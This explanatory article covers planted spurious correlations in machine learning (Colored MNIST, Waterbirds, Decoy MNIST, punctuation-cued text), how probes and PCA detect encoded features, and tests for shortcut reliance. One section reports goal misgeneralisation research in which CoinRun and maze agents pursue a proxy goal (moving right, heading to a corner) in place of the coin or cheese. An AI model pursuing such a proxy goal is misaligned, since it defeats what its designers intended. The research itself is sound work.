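# Planted Spurious Correlations and the Detection of Hidden Features in Neural Networks

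## What a planted correlation is and how features are read from a network

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into classes. The labels give the right answer but not the reason for it, so the network may learn to rely on a property that merely accompanies the right answer. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a classifier of cows and camels whose training photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier can do well on these photographs by sorting landscapes, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. To study such failures under controlled conditions, researchers plant a correlation by building a dataset in which an irrelevant property accompanies the label at a strength they choose. They then train a network on the dataset and look inside the network for traces of that property.

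### Red and green digits

The best-known example is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and each image is tinted, usually red for high digits and green for low ones. The shape of the digit is the *core feature*, the property that defines the label and stays predictive when conditions change. Colour is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. If the trained network bases its predictions on colour, colour has become a *shortcut*.

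The *agreement rate* is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature predicts the correct label. In the Colored MNIST training data it is 85%. With two classes of equal size, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 85% agreement is a correlation of 0.70 and 50% agreement is no correlation. Out of 1,000 training images, about 425 are red with the label "high", 425 green with "low", 75 green with "high" and 75 red with "low". Each of these four combinations of label and spurious feature is a *group*. The two small groups matter most because a network that classifies by colour alone gets every image in them wrong while scoring 85% overall. Researchers therefore often report accuracy on the worst group.

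*Standard training*, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, this means searching for the function f that minimises (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where L measures how wrong a single prediction is. Nothing in this formula favours shape over colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so reading the shape perfectly gives the right label only 75% of the time, while reading the colour gives it 85% of the time.

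### When a correlation counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. This correlation is spurious but stable, so one could predict tides from moonlight reasonably well.

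Machine-learning researchers usually don't use "spurious" in the causal sense. Bell and Wang found a causal definition in only 12 of 287 papers. Correlations were called spurious because they would not generalise to new data in 44% of the papers, because they were irrelevant to the task in 36%, because relying on them would do harm in 28%, and because a human would not use them in 18%. Many papers gave more than one of these reasons. Colored MNIST fits the causal definition badly because the program that builds it draws each colour from the label, so the label causes the colour. It better fits Arjovsky and colleagues' own rule of thumb that a correlation is spurious if we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past.

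People's expectations depend on the purpose of the task, though. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds that mostly appear against matching backgrounds. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird, but if the task were to classify the same images by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. Context can also be a useful guide, and *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of bias, notes that people use it too.

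Sources disagree on whether a correlation's strength affects whether it is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and this seems right. If every 7 in the training set were red, redness would still not be part of what makes a digit a 7. The correlation would just be harder to detect, because every training image would fit it.

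### Why plant one

Shortcuts also turn up in ordinary data. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a position that differed between hospitals. Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) report in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* that almost half of the benign cases in a collection of skin-lesion photographs contain a coloured patch, while none of the malignant ones do. These cases show that the problem is real, but they are poorly suited to testing a detection method because nobody has a full list of what the networks learned. If a method finds nothing, the network may have learned no shortcuts, or the method may have missed them.

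Researchers who plant a correlation know in advance what it is, so they can test both the model and the detection method against it. To test the model, they can reverse the colours in a test set and see whether accuracy collapses. To test the detection method, they can use the recorded colour of every image to check whether the features the method flagged separate red from green. They can also run the method on a network trained with 50% agreement between colour and label to see how often it gives a false positive.

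Planted correlations are less realistic than those found in ordinary data. Le and colleagues themselves call Colored MNIST simple and its correlation strong. A method that detects a digit's colour may therefore still miss a subtler feature, such as a faint hospital marking, though a method that misses the colour is unlikely to find the marking.

### In the data, encoded, used

"The network has a colour bias" can mean several things, which need different evidence. It can mean that colour correlates with the label *in the data*, which can be checked by counting images. It can mean that the network *encodes* colour, so its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute for an image, carry information about colour. Or it can mean that the network *uses* colour, so its predictions would change if only the colour changed.

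Le and colleagues' experiment on Colored MNIST shows all three in one network. The agreement rate in the data was 85%. After standard training, they took the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, and sorted them into eight clusters with an algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels. The clusters were 99.99% pure by colour and 85.13% pure by class. The class purity nearly equals the agreement rate, as it would if the clusters were formed by colour alone. The network therefore encoded colour very prominently. When they tested it on images whose colour indicated the right label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell to 16.9%. Accuracy would have been 10% if the network had used only colour and about 75% if it had used only shape, so it was mostly, though perhaps not entirely, using colour.

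*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks, proves that being able to read a property from a representation does not imply that the classifier uses it. In the counterexample, the representation carries two properties, M and Z, but the prediction depends only on Z. M can be read from the activations, yet changing it does not change the output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same gap in both directions in a working network. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each, to count shapes on a grid. They copied vectors from one image's run into another's to see whether the predicted count changed to match, and separately trained simple classifiers to read the count from the same vectors. In the final layers, the classifiers read the count from the object patches with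 over 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors had no effect on the prediction. In the middle layers, copying flipped the prediction, although the classifiers read the count poorly. The study used one network, a toy task and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that the gap can exist but not how common it is.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a model encodes a feature without appearing to use it. It checked 63 signal features across 15 combinations of dataset and model, 945 cases in all. In 68.6% of them, erasing the feature from the activations gave evidence that the model used it. In 21.1% the model encoded the feature but the test found no such evidence, and in 10.4% the model did not encode it. Brain recordings are very different from coloured digits, but a researcher who assumed that every encoded feature was used would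 have been wrong, or at least unsupported, in just under a quarter of the cases where the feature was encoded.

### Representations as vectors, features as directions

For every input, a layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit. This list is the layer's *representation* of the input, and it can be treated as a vector h, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units (768 in Huang and Chang's transformer). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers therefore look for *directions* in the space rather than reading units one at a time. A colour direction would be a vector v of length one such that the projection v·h, the distance of h along v, is high for red digits and low for green ones.

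Directions are a natural way to describe features at the penultimate layer because the output layer computes a class score as a weighted sum, w·h + b. Moving h one unit along v therefore changes the score by w·v. If v is perpendicular to w, the score does not change, even though the layer encodes colour along v.

It is an open question how generally networks represent features as directions. The idea goes back at least to word embeddings, vectors that language models assign to words, in which "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all features this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version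 is hard to refute, but for the same reason it is little help in predicting how a network represents a new feature. Whether a search finds a direction also depends on defining the feature correctly. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached 62–75% accuracy at reading whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% at reading whether the piece was "mine" or "yours". A two-valued property such as red versus green is about the easiest case, but even there a failed search for a direction does not prove that the information is missing.

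### The linear probe

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a representation to predict a labelled property. The researcher freezes the network, runs images through it, and records the vector h and the property of interest, such as colour, for each image. The probe estimates the probability of red as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, w and b, to fit the colour labels. If the probe predicts colour well on images it was not trained on, colour is linearly readable from the layer that produced h, and w gives a candidate colour direction.

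A more powerful classifier would read out more than a linear one, but there are reasons to use a linear one. One, which *Use and usability* (2026) discusses, is that a simple decoder stands in for what the next layer could pick up. Another is that a powerful probe may compute the feature itself rather than read it from the network. Barez and colleagues describe a control for this, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better it does on the real ones.

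A planted correlation can make a probe appear to find a feature that the network does not represent. In the Colored MNIST training data, the class of the digit, low or high, matches the colour in 67.5% of the images (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15), because both are correlated with the label. A colour probe on a network that sees only greyscale images could therefore reach 67.5% accuracy by reading shape. Training and testing the probe on images with randomly assigned colours avoids this problem, because shape then predicts colour only 50% of the time. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, treats "a correlated signal can be extracted" as the weakest sense in which a network represents something, and "editing the signal steers the model" as a much stronger one.

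Even a clean probe result shows only that a network encodes a property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limit to the probe being trained separately from the network. The probe's success shows that the representation correlates with the property, but not that the network uses the property in its predictions. An experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports this. Removing the internal features that a probe shared with the model's output flipped that output substantially more than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

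### Principal component analysis

A probe can be trained to find colour only if someone has thought of colour and labelled it. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) uses no labels and finds the directions along which the activations vary most, in four steps.

1. Collect the activations h₁, …, hₙ of one layer for n inputs.
2. Subtract their mean m from each, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
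3. Form the covariance matrix S = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − m)(hᵢ − m)ᵀ, which records how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. (Some authors divide by n − 1, which leaves the directions unchanged.)
4. Find the eigenvectors of S, the directions a for which Sa = λa, and put them in order of their eigenvalues λ, largest first.

These directions are the principal components. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show why they are eigenvectors. The variance of the data along a unit vector a is aᵀSa, and maximising it over unit vectors gives the equation in step 4, with λ equal to the variance along a. Each later component has the greatest variance of any direction at right angles to the earlier ones. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of the total variance that its component explains.

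For example, a layer might have two units, and a small test set might contain equal numbers of red low, red high, green low and green high digits. If, after centring, the red low digits are at (4, 2), the red high ones at (2, 4), the green low ones at (−2, −4) and the green high ones at (−4, −2), the points form a long, thin cloud running from the green images at bottom left to the red ones at top right. The variance of each unit is 10 and their covariance is 8, so the eigenvalues are 18 and 2. The first component points along the diagonal (1, 1), explains 90% of the variance and separates red from green. The second points along (1, −1), explains the other 10% and separates low from high.

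PCA does not label its components, so someone has to look at the images at either end of the long axis to see that it represents colour. Jolliffe and Cadima note that which end is positive is arbitrary. PCA also ranks directions by variance alone, and a direction with large variance does not necessarily matter to the prediction. Barez and colleagues add that real features often overlap, whereas principal components must be perpendicular, and that PCA generally performs worse than simple methods trained on labels. But those methods can find only what someone has already labelled. On a planted dataset, a researcher can run PCA without the colour labels, as one would have to with an unknown shortcut, and then use the labels to check which component, if any, separates red from green.

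## How to build a dataset with a planted correlation

To plant a correlation, a builder takes a labelled dataset, adds a property to every example, and uses a random rule to set how often that property matches the label. Colored MNIST does this with digits and Waterbirds with photographs. Small changes to either recipe alter what an experiment can prove.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues made two versions of the data for training and one for testing, and they call each version an environment. A program processes every image the same way.

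1. It assigns a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. It flips this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. It copies the final label to make a colour code, then flips the code with probability p. The value of p is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. It colours the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

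Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The corresponding correlations are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.8.

Arjovsky and colleagues used two training environments because they were proposing invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) generalised the recipe, with separate settings for the label noise and the colour flips. They point out that no algorithm could tell which of the two features was spurious if the colour flips were equally frequent in both environments. Standard training pools the environments, so only the average agreement rate matters. If the environments are the same size, that average is the 85% given earlier.

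### What colour and shape are worth

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for the shape class and one for the colour. In the pooled training data, shape matches the final label with probability 0.75 and colour with probability 0.85. The two bits are independent given the label, so multiplying the shape and colour probabilities gives the probability of each of the four combinations of match and mismatch.

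| Which features match the label | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Both shape and colour | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Shape only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Shape and colour indicate different labels in 32.5% of the training images. Colour is right in 21.25% of the training images and wrong in the other 11.25%, so it is right in about 65% of these conflicts. The most accurate rule is therefore to always follow colour, which scores 85% in training and 10% in the test.

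Shape still carries some information. Shape and colour are both right in 94% of the training images where they agree, so a network that minimises its loss should be more confident on those images. Kamath and colleagues calculate the best possible outputs under a squared loss, with the labels written as +1 and −1. The output has size 0.89 when the features agree and 0.31 when they conflict, and in both cases it has the sign that colour predicts. Encoding shape can therefore reduce a network's loss by adjusting its confidence, even if shape never changes its answer.

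Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on these data and averaged the results over ten runs. The last two rows of the table are calculated.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Rule that uses only colour | 85% | 10% |
| Rule that reads shape perfectly | 75% | 75% |

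The training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than any rule based on shape and colour could reach, so the network must have memorised some of the training images. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is slightly better than the colour-only rule would achieve. If the network always followed shape and colour when they agreed, it must have followed shape in about 11% of the conflicts. The greyscale network's 73.0% corresponds to classifying the shape correctly in 96% of the images, since label noise limits even a perfect shape classifier to 75%. Shape could therefore be learned well, but the network given colour mostly didn't use it.

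### Label noise, and designs without it

Because of the label noise, colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does, so a network that relies on colour gets a lower training loss than one that relies on shape. Colored MNIST alone therefore can't show that networks favour easy features over hard ones.

Without the second step of the recipe, shape would predict every training label and colour would still predict 85% of them. If a network still followed colour, a much more plausible explanation would be that colour is easier to learn, since it would no longer be the better predictor.

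There is still a good argument for keeping the noise, because testing a detection method requires a network that has certainly learned the shortcut, and the noise makes that very likely. However, even a network that classifies perfectly by shape gets only 75% in every group, so a network can overcome the shortcut and still look mediocre.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a noise-free dataset in which either of two features is enough to classify every image correctly. The images are 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. Their network used the corners every time they retrained it from new random weights. When they penalised sensitivity to the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead, which shows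 that it could learn either rule.

Decoy MNIST keeps all ten digits as separate classes and adds a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the brightness of the square is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 comes with a white square and a 9 with a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness is random. The network scored 98% in training and 96% in the test on ordinary MNIST, compared with 99.6% and 55% on Decoy MNIST.

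Test accuracy still fell by 41 points here, even though the shape predicted the digit almost as well as the square did. The classifier relied only partly on the square. A classifier that used only the square would have scored about 10%, because the square's brightness is unrelated to the digit in the test images. A score of 55% is roughly what we would expect if the square determined the answer in a little under half of the images.

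### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds from two photograph collections. The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), which gives each bird's species and marks the pixels it occupies. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of pictures of locations. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

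In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists the sizes of the four groups, which add up to 4,795 images.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Landbirds make up 77% of the images, so a classifier that always answers "landbird" is 77% accurate. Because of this imbalance, the formula from the first section (twice the agreement rate minus one) slightly overestimates the correlation, giving 0.90 when the true value is 0.87.

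A land background predicts the type of bird more reliably than a water background does. Landbirds make up 98% of the birds on land, while waterbirds make up 85% of the birds on water. The 56 waterbirds on land, the rarest group, therefore also have the most misleading background.

Unlike the training set, Sagawa and colleagues' validation set (the images for tuning the training settings) and test set show half of the birds of each class on land and half on water. They could balance the sets this way because they chose which background to paste each bird onto. In CelebA, another dataset they used, the label is a celebrity's hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training photographs show blond men, and nobody can generate more. Jo and colleagues counted 180 photographs of blond men in its test set.

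Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training set, so a classifier that looked only at the background would have a reported average of 95%, even though it would get only 50% of the balanced test images right. The balanced validation set also helps with tuning, but a real project could not count on having one. Someone who didn't know about the shortcut would have a validation set as skewed as the training data, and Sagawa and colleagues expect that this would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier.

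Since almost every Waterbirds label is correct, the bird predicts the label better than the background does. In this respect, Waterbirds resembles Colored MNIST without the label noise. Sagawa and colleagues found that networks relied on the background anyway, so its predictive value can't fully explain why they used it.

### Errors in Waterbirds

Some landbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds. Jo and colleagues name three such species, the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark, and credit the discovery to a 2022 paper by Asgari and colleagues. The list of seabirds includes the tern, so the errors probably came from a text search that matched "tern" in "Western" and "Eastern".

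The label errors affect results. Jo and colleagues tested Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues' paper that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with corrected ones. The five methods in their comparison that use group labels scored between 89.2% and 90.8% with the original labels. Correcting the labels therefore changed Group DRO's score by more than twice the gap between the best and worst of these methods, so a ranking based on such gaps means little.

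The smallest group is also too small to represent waterbirds on land in general. A few dozen images can easily share a property that nobody planted or recorded. To see how much the group's make-up matters, Jo and colleagues put only waterfowl into it in training and only seabirds in the test. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.7% with this change and 94.1% on the corrected data without it.

The pictures are also visibly collages, such as an albatross in a bamboo forest. A network might respond to the cut edges, but these appear in all four groups, so they give no direct clue to the label. The greater concern is that results on collages may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

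### Choosing the agreement rate

The most important choice is whether the planted feature matches the label in every training image. It does in Decoy MNIST, so a rule based on the square fits the training labels as well as a rule based on the digit. Which rule the network learns then depends on the training procedure, not on evidence in the data. Perfect agreement is therefore the cleanest setting for testing which features training favours.

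Perfect agreement also leaves the conflicting groups empty, so many other methods lack the examples they need. Researchers cannot give these groups extra weight in training, measure accuracy on them before the test, or look for them among the images the network gets wrong. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) remarks that the lack of randomness in Decoy MNIST's rule makes it harder to restore the original accuracy.

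When the planted feature agrees with the label in fewer than 100% of images, the number of conflicting images matters as well as their share. Waterbirds has 240 conflicting images, which is 5% of its training set. A dataset of 1,000 images with 99% agreement would have only ten, and a large network could memorise those while using the planted feature to classify the rest.

To test a detector, a builder should make several versions of the dataset with different rates of agreement between the planted feature and the label, including one with 50% agreement to check for false positives.

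### Choosing the cue

Cues differ greatly in size. In Decoy MNIST the square covers 16 of 784 pixels, about 2% of the image. In Colored MNIST the colour covers the whole digit, and in Waterbirds the spurious feature is everything except the bird. Cue size matters for detection because small cues more closely resemble the hospital markings and skin patches found in real medical images.

The cue's position also matters. The grey square never overlaps the digit, so the builder knows which pixels belong to the cue. Ross and colleagues used this to check two methods that mark the pixels a prediction depends on. On an image of a 7 that their network had classified as a 3, both methods marked the square in the corner. The same check would not work on Colored MNIST, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a map of important pixels would look similar whichever one the network used.

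Results are hard to compare because several datasets with small differences of this kind share a name. In the 2021 study of convolutional networks, which put a square in all four corners, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 72.5%. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) reports 63.9% for standard training on Decoy MNIST, averaged over groups, and 22.4% for the worst group. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), "Decoy-MNIST" is a different dataset, in which a coloured patch sits beside the digit and the two randomly swap places. Colored MNIST also varies. Jo and colleagues' version has an agreement rate of 80% and pairs red with the low digits.

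### Choosing what causes the correlation

In Colored MNIST, the program chooses each image's colour based on its final label, after adding noise to the labels. If the noise changes the label of a 3 to "high", the program usually colours the digit red. The colour therefore gives information about whether the label was flipped, which the shape does not.

The order of the steps is decisive. If the program drew the colour from the preliminary label instead, the digit class would be a shared cause of the colour and the final label. Colour would match the final label only 67.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15), and it would add no information about that label once the digit was known. With enough data, the best predictor would ignore colour. The same is true of Waterbirds, apart from the labelling errors, because the bird alone determines the label.

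Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared four versions of Colored MNIST that differ in how the correlation arises. In the original, the label causes the colour. In the second, a hidden factor influences both, so colour again helps predict the label even when the shape is known. The third combines these two mechanisms. In the fourth, the correlation comes only from biased selection of the images. Standard training did poorly on the first three however much data it had, but on the fourth it did about as well as invariant risk minimisation.

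The right version depends on the real problem that the dataset should imitate. Ahuja and colleagues note that many datasets contain no features caused by the label, for example when people label the images by looking at them. Arjovsky and colleagues mention X-ray images whose labels come from a biopsy. There the disease affects both the image and the label, so the image can contain effects of what the network has to predict. Colored MNIST represents this second kind of problem, so a method that succeeds on it may have no advantage on the first kind.

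### Choosing the network

Researchers usually train the small networks for Colored MNIST from random weights. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues started with a ResNet50 (a standard image network) already trained on other images.

The origin of a feature is easy to establish when a network is trained from scratch, because anything it encodes about colour beyond what random weights would pass on must come from the planted dataset. A pretrained network very probably distinguishes forests from lakes before it is trained on the bird images, so a background direction in its activations is weak evidence that it learned the planted correlation. To find out what the correlation added, a researcher can compare the newly trained network with its original pretrained version and with a copy trained on birds whose backgrounds are random.

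One reason to use pretraining is that people build most image classifiers that way. Another is that 4,795 pictures is a small dataset for training a large network from scratch. Without pretraining, a network might do badly on waterbirds on land simply because it never learned to recognise birds.

### Building the test sets

A single test set can't distinguish between all the possible explanations for a score. The table shows what three simple strategies would achieve on Colored MNIST with its label noise. The test images in the last row show a patch of colour and no digit, and an answer counts as correct if it is the class associated with that colour in training.

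| Test set | Uses only colour | Uses only shape | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images, 85% agreement as in training | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Balanced, 50% agreement | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Inverted, 10% agreement | 10% | 75% | 50% |
| Colour without a digit | 100% | 50% | 50% |

On balanced images, a network that uses only colour gets the same score as one that has learned nothing. The inverted set distinguishes the two, because only a network that follows the cue would score far below chance on it. Inversion is artificial, though, because real-world correlations weaken more often than they reverse. Images with only the cue show that colour is enough to produce an answer, but they look unlike anything in the training data, which alone may make a network behave oddly.

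The original Colored MNIST has no set like the one in the first row, so the 87.4% for standard training reflects both what the network learned about colour and what it memorised.

### Words and sounds

The same method works for any kind of data to which a builder can add something. In images, a coloured border serves the same purpose as a grey square and covers nothing important. In sound recordings, a builder could add rain noise to 95% of the clips in one class and 5% in the other, and adjust its volume to make the cue more or less noticeable.

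For text, Choe and colleagues used punctuation. They took 67,350 training examples from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and removed the punctuation at the end of each. Then they added new punctuation, pairing full stops with positive labels and exclamation marks with negative ones, at the same rates as in Colored MNIST and with the same 25% label noise. They chose punctuation because it leaves a sentence's meaning and grammar intact. A planted word might change the meaning, and therefore the correct label.

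Unlike Colored MNIST, this dataset has fresh test sentences at both training rates of agreement, 80% and 90%. A simple classifier that averages the word vectors in a sentence scored 71.2% on the test sentences with 80% agreement and 81.8% on those with 90%. With the punctuation inverted, it scored 30.4%, compared with 61.5% for the same classifier trained with the label noise but without the planted marks. A rule based only on the punctuation would have scored 80%, 90% and 10% on the three tests. The classifier therefore relied heavily on the punctuation but also made some use of the words.

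Ghitu and colleagues made a text version of Decoy MNIST from IMDB film reviews. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 50.0% over the groups and 0.1% on the worst group, about what a classifier would get by using only the planted cue.

### CoinRun

The correlation can also be between a goal and a place. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to earn reward by trial and error. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for these agents. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. Only the coin gives a reward. A level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates as many different levels as an experiment requires.

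In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so the coin and that location have a spurious correlation with 100% agreement. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this correlation to find out what agents learn to pursue. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with the coin at the right end, next to a wall, and then moved it to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

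Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. In a game, one can tell the two apart by watching where the agent goes, whereas in an image classifier both would appear as the same wrong label.

Scores in such a game need a baseline, because an agent heading for the end often runs into the coin by accident. The later study *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent that ignored the coin still got it 55.5% of the time. An agent trained in the standard way did only 3.63 percentage points better, and even that difference may have come from dodging more obstacles. Without the baseline, a success rate of 59% would look like evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek the coin.

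The experiment also revealed a difficulty that affects every planted dataset, which is that a single feature can have several properties a network might learn. Langosco and colleagues had separated the coin from the end of the level, but the end is both on the right and marked by a wall. To test which of these the agents were following, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agents reached the wall 114 times, and every time they went through it and kept moving right. Their behaviour therefore fitted "move right" better than "go to the wall".

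The agents also have a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So one planted correlation had led to two different shortcuts in the same agent. The builder of a dataset knows what went into it but may still be wrong about which aspect of it the network uses. In Waterbirds, for example, a network that relies on the water background could be using the color blue, a flat horizon or the texture of waves.

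Langosco and colleagues then varied the agreement rate. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomizing more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment, got the same result, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find coins everywhere else.

Other tasks needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in a maze game to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed randomly in larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. In Waterbirds, 5% of the backgrounds are mismatched, which is more than the 2% that helped so much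 in CoinRun, yet standard training still produces networks that rely on the background. The proportion of counterexamples needed depends on the task, so a builder has to try several rates.

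## How to tell whether the trained model relies on the shortcut

Researchers can test whether a network relies on a shortcut by using its predictions, without looking at its activations. They change how the cue appears in the test data and see how the predictions change. The common tests differ in how well they rule out other explanations for a bad result.

### Accuracy in each group

The simplest test is to compute accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue. The lowest of these figures is the *worst-group accuracy*. A classifier that used only the background in Waterbirds would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

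A low score in one group can have causes other than the cue. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a model classified 97.3% of landbirds on land correctly but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land. Both groups have the same background, so a bias towards the more common class could also produce this gap. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water is more informative, because only the background differs systematically between those two groups.

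Even that gap may not come from the planted data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, had an average accuracy of 75.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% on Waterbirds without further training. CLIP may have learned a similar correlation from ordinary photographs, or it may have trouble with collages. *SpurLens* (2025), which found gaps in language models that accept images, warns that the synthetic look of the pictures could itself cause errors. Interpreting the gap therefore also requires the comparison with a copy trained on random backgrounds.

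Small groups also make the figure noisy. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the validation set has 133 waterbirds on water and the test set has 642, which is half of the waterbirds in each set. If a network's true accuracy on a group is 60%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 133 images and 2 points with 642. A validation set as skewed as the training data would have only about 13 waterbirds on land, and the standard error would be about 14 points.

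### An inverted test set

In an inverted test set, the cue usually points to the wrong label. If q is the share of test images in which cue and label agree, then

accuracy = q × (accuracy where they agree) + (1 − q) × (accuracy where they conflict).

If nothing else about the images changes, inverting the correlation in the test set only changes the proportions of groups whose accuracy the researcher could have measured separately. Accuracy far below chance is still a clear sign that the model relies on the cue. For example, Jo and colleagues report that standard training on Colored MNIST gives an average accuracy of 12.9%, with 3.4% in the worst group.

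A fairly high score is harder to interpret. A network with 95% accuracy where the cue and label agree and 75% where they conflict would score 77% on a test set where they agree in 10% of examples. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the task was somewhat difficult and miss the 20-point gap.

### The cue alone

If a patch of red with no digit makes the network answer "high", red is enough to produce that answer, but it may not decide the answer when there is a digit. The network might use colour only when it has no shape to use. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) made a similar point about natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

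### Pairs that differ only in the cue

The most direct test is to show the network the same input twice with only the cue changed, such as one handwritten 3 in red and then in green. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs for which the prediction changes. It would be 100% for a network that used only colour and 0% for one that used only shape. Because each image is compared with itself, label noise and differences in difficulty between groups don't affect the result.

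Counting the predictions that flip when the background changes can reveal more reliance on the background than comparing accuracy does. Suppose a researcher pastes 100 waterbirds onto both water and land backgrounds, and the network gets 40 of them right only on water and 5 right only on land. Accuracy differs by 35 points between the backgrounds, but 45 predictions flipped. The accuracy difference is smaller because the 5 birds it got right only on land offset 5 of the other 40.

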